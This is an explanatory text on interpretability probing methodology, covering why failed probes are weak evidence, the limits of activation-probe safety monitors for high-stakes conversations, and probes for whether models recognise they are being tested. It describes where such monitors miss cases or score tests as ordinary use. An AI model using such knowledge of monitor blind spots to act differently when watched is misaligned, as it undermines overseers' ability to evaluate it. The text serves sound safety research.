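### Why a failure counts for less than a success

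A property is present in a model if it is decodable at any site, so one successful, well-controlled probe is enough to show that it is present. Showing that it is absent would require ruling out every site and every reasonable kind of probe.

Suppose we initially think there is a 50% chance that a model represents some property. If it does, a probe at the chosen site has a 30% chance of success, because the site may be the wrong one. If it doesn't, the probe still has a 5% chance of success because of luck or a shortcut. Then:

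```
after a success:  0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05) = 86%
after a failure:  0.70 / (0.70 + 0.95) = 42%
```

The success raises our estimate that the model has the property by 36 points, while the failure lowers it by only 8. A failure is much stronger evidence at a site where we would expect to find the property. If a probe there had a 90% chance of detecting the property when the model has it, a failure would lower our estimate to about 10%. Researchers can justify a figure that high by showing that the same kind of probe detects similar properties at the site. Good baselines make a success more convincing because they reduce the 5% chance that the probe succeeds when the model lacks the property.

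In Robbani's survey results, for groups defined by religion and party, distances in the best layer of the residual stream correlated at 0.26 with distances between the groups' real answers. For the best attention head, the correlation was about 0.5, even after correction for choosing the head. Measuring only the residual stream would have made the model look much worse at separating these groups.

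A probe may also fail because it learned something too specific to its training data. Rubin and colleagues trained probes on untrained networks. The probes did better than chance on new numbered sentences, but fell to about chance when the researchers removed the numbering. The information about the altered sentence may still have been there in a form these probes had not learned to detect.

### What a quiet safety probe shows

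Safety researchers train probes to flag dangerous requests or cases where a model seems to recognise a test. People may then take a low score as reassurance.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm. They read the residual stream of Llama 3.3 70B before the norm, at layer 31 of 80. Their best probes combined information from every token and had an average AUROC above 0.91 on new datasets, while probes on the last token alone did consistently worse.

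Even so, at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones. If 1 conversation in 100 is high-stakes, 10,000 conversations would divide up like this:

| | High-stakes | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 43 | 99 |
| Not flagged | 57 | 9,801 |

If the probe doesn't flag a conversation, the chance that it is high-stakes falls from 1% to about 0.6%. That helps in deciding which conversations to check more closely, but it is poor evidence that any one of them is safe. A lower threshold would catch more high-stakes conversations but raise more false alarms, which is why McKenzie and colleagues recommend the probe as a first filter before a monitor that needs more compute.

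Some of the probe's misses are predictable, because jokes and reassuring words, as in "responsible money laundering", can lower its score. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that Llama may misread the intent behind a joke, but it may instead recognise the danger in a form that the probe doesn't detect. A low score is compatible with both possibilities, so it doesn't show that Llama failed to recognise the danger.

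The choice of site matters even more when probing whether a model recognises that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models with up to 49 billion parameters. They derived a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, each presenting the same task once as a test and once as ordinary use, then checked whether it separated benchmark questions from real conversations. The best layer in each model had an AUROC above 0.7, but many other layers were near or below chance.

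In Nemotron 49B, the probe at the last token reached an AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers and stayed near chance after that. When Heidari and colleagues averaged the scores over all tokens, the middle layers separated benchmark questions from real conversations in the wrong direction, with an AUROC of about 0.3. The benchmark questions were scored as more like ordinary use than the real conversations were. A monitor at that site would therefore tend to raise fewer alerts during a test than during real use.

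A high score also doesn't prove test awareness, because the benchmark questions and real conversations differed in topic and style, and the probe may partly detect those differences. Heidari and colleagues note that random directions had an AUROC of about 0.5, but that can't rule out this explanation. A direction and its opposite always have AUROCs that add up to 1, so random directions average 0.5 for any two sets of prompts. A baseline that uses only the prompts' wording would be more informative.

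A model's written output is no better as a sole check. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign that it recognised a test, and the probe's score barely predicted which outputs showed one. Yet steering along the probe's direction made some models mention being tested much more often. In Qwen3-8B, it raised the average rating for such remarks by up to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction can therefore influence what a model writes even if the probe's score without steering doesn't predict it. If neither the probe nor the written answer shows signs that the model recognises a test, the model may still represent the test at another site.

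### Four claims reworded

| Overstated | Supported by the evidence |
|---|---|
| Language models know 40% more than they express. | In three models, a linear probe on hidden states ranked correct answers above wrong ones more reliably than three scores based on output probabilities. The average relative gap was 40%, at a layer chosen on separate questions. |
| The model knows the answer but doesn't tell us. | The position of the relevant item is linearly decodable at the last token, in at least one layer, even when the model answers incorrectly. |
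| The model can't report changes to its own activations. | OLMo 3 32B identified the altered sentence in 37.7% of trials when researchers added a strong vector after block 6, and in 89.6% when they added it after block 0. |
| The probe stayed quiet, so the model didn't realise it was being tested. | The probe's score at this layer and token was below the threshold. The probe misses a known share of test prompts at that threshold, and the model may represent the test elsewhere. |

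The reworded claims are longer, but a paper can give the details once and use a short phrase such as "decodable at layer 20" from then on.

### What to report

A short table can give readers what they need to judge a claim. This one uses the introspection experiment as an example:

| Item | Example from Rubin and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Component | Residual stream |
| Point within the component | End of the block |
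| Layer | Block 24 of 64, counting from 0, which is h(25) |
| Token position | Last token of the prompt, just before the answer |
| Normalisation | Before any norm |
| Choice of site | Fixed after the researchers had examined a wider range of settings |
| Probe | Logistic regression with nine classes, trained on 288 trials and tested on held-out passages |
| Baselines | 11.1% for guessing and 12.0% for shuffled labels with injection after block 6; 37.2% for the untrained model with injection after block 0 |
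| Other sites tried | Every fourth layer and the last layer, always after the injection |
| Intervention | Vectors added after five different blocks at five strengths; no test of whether the model's answer depends on the features the probe reads |
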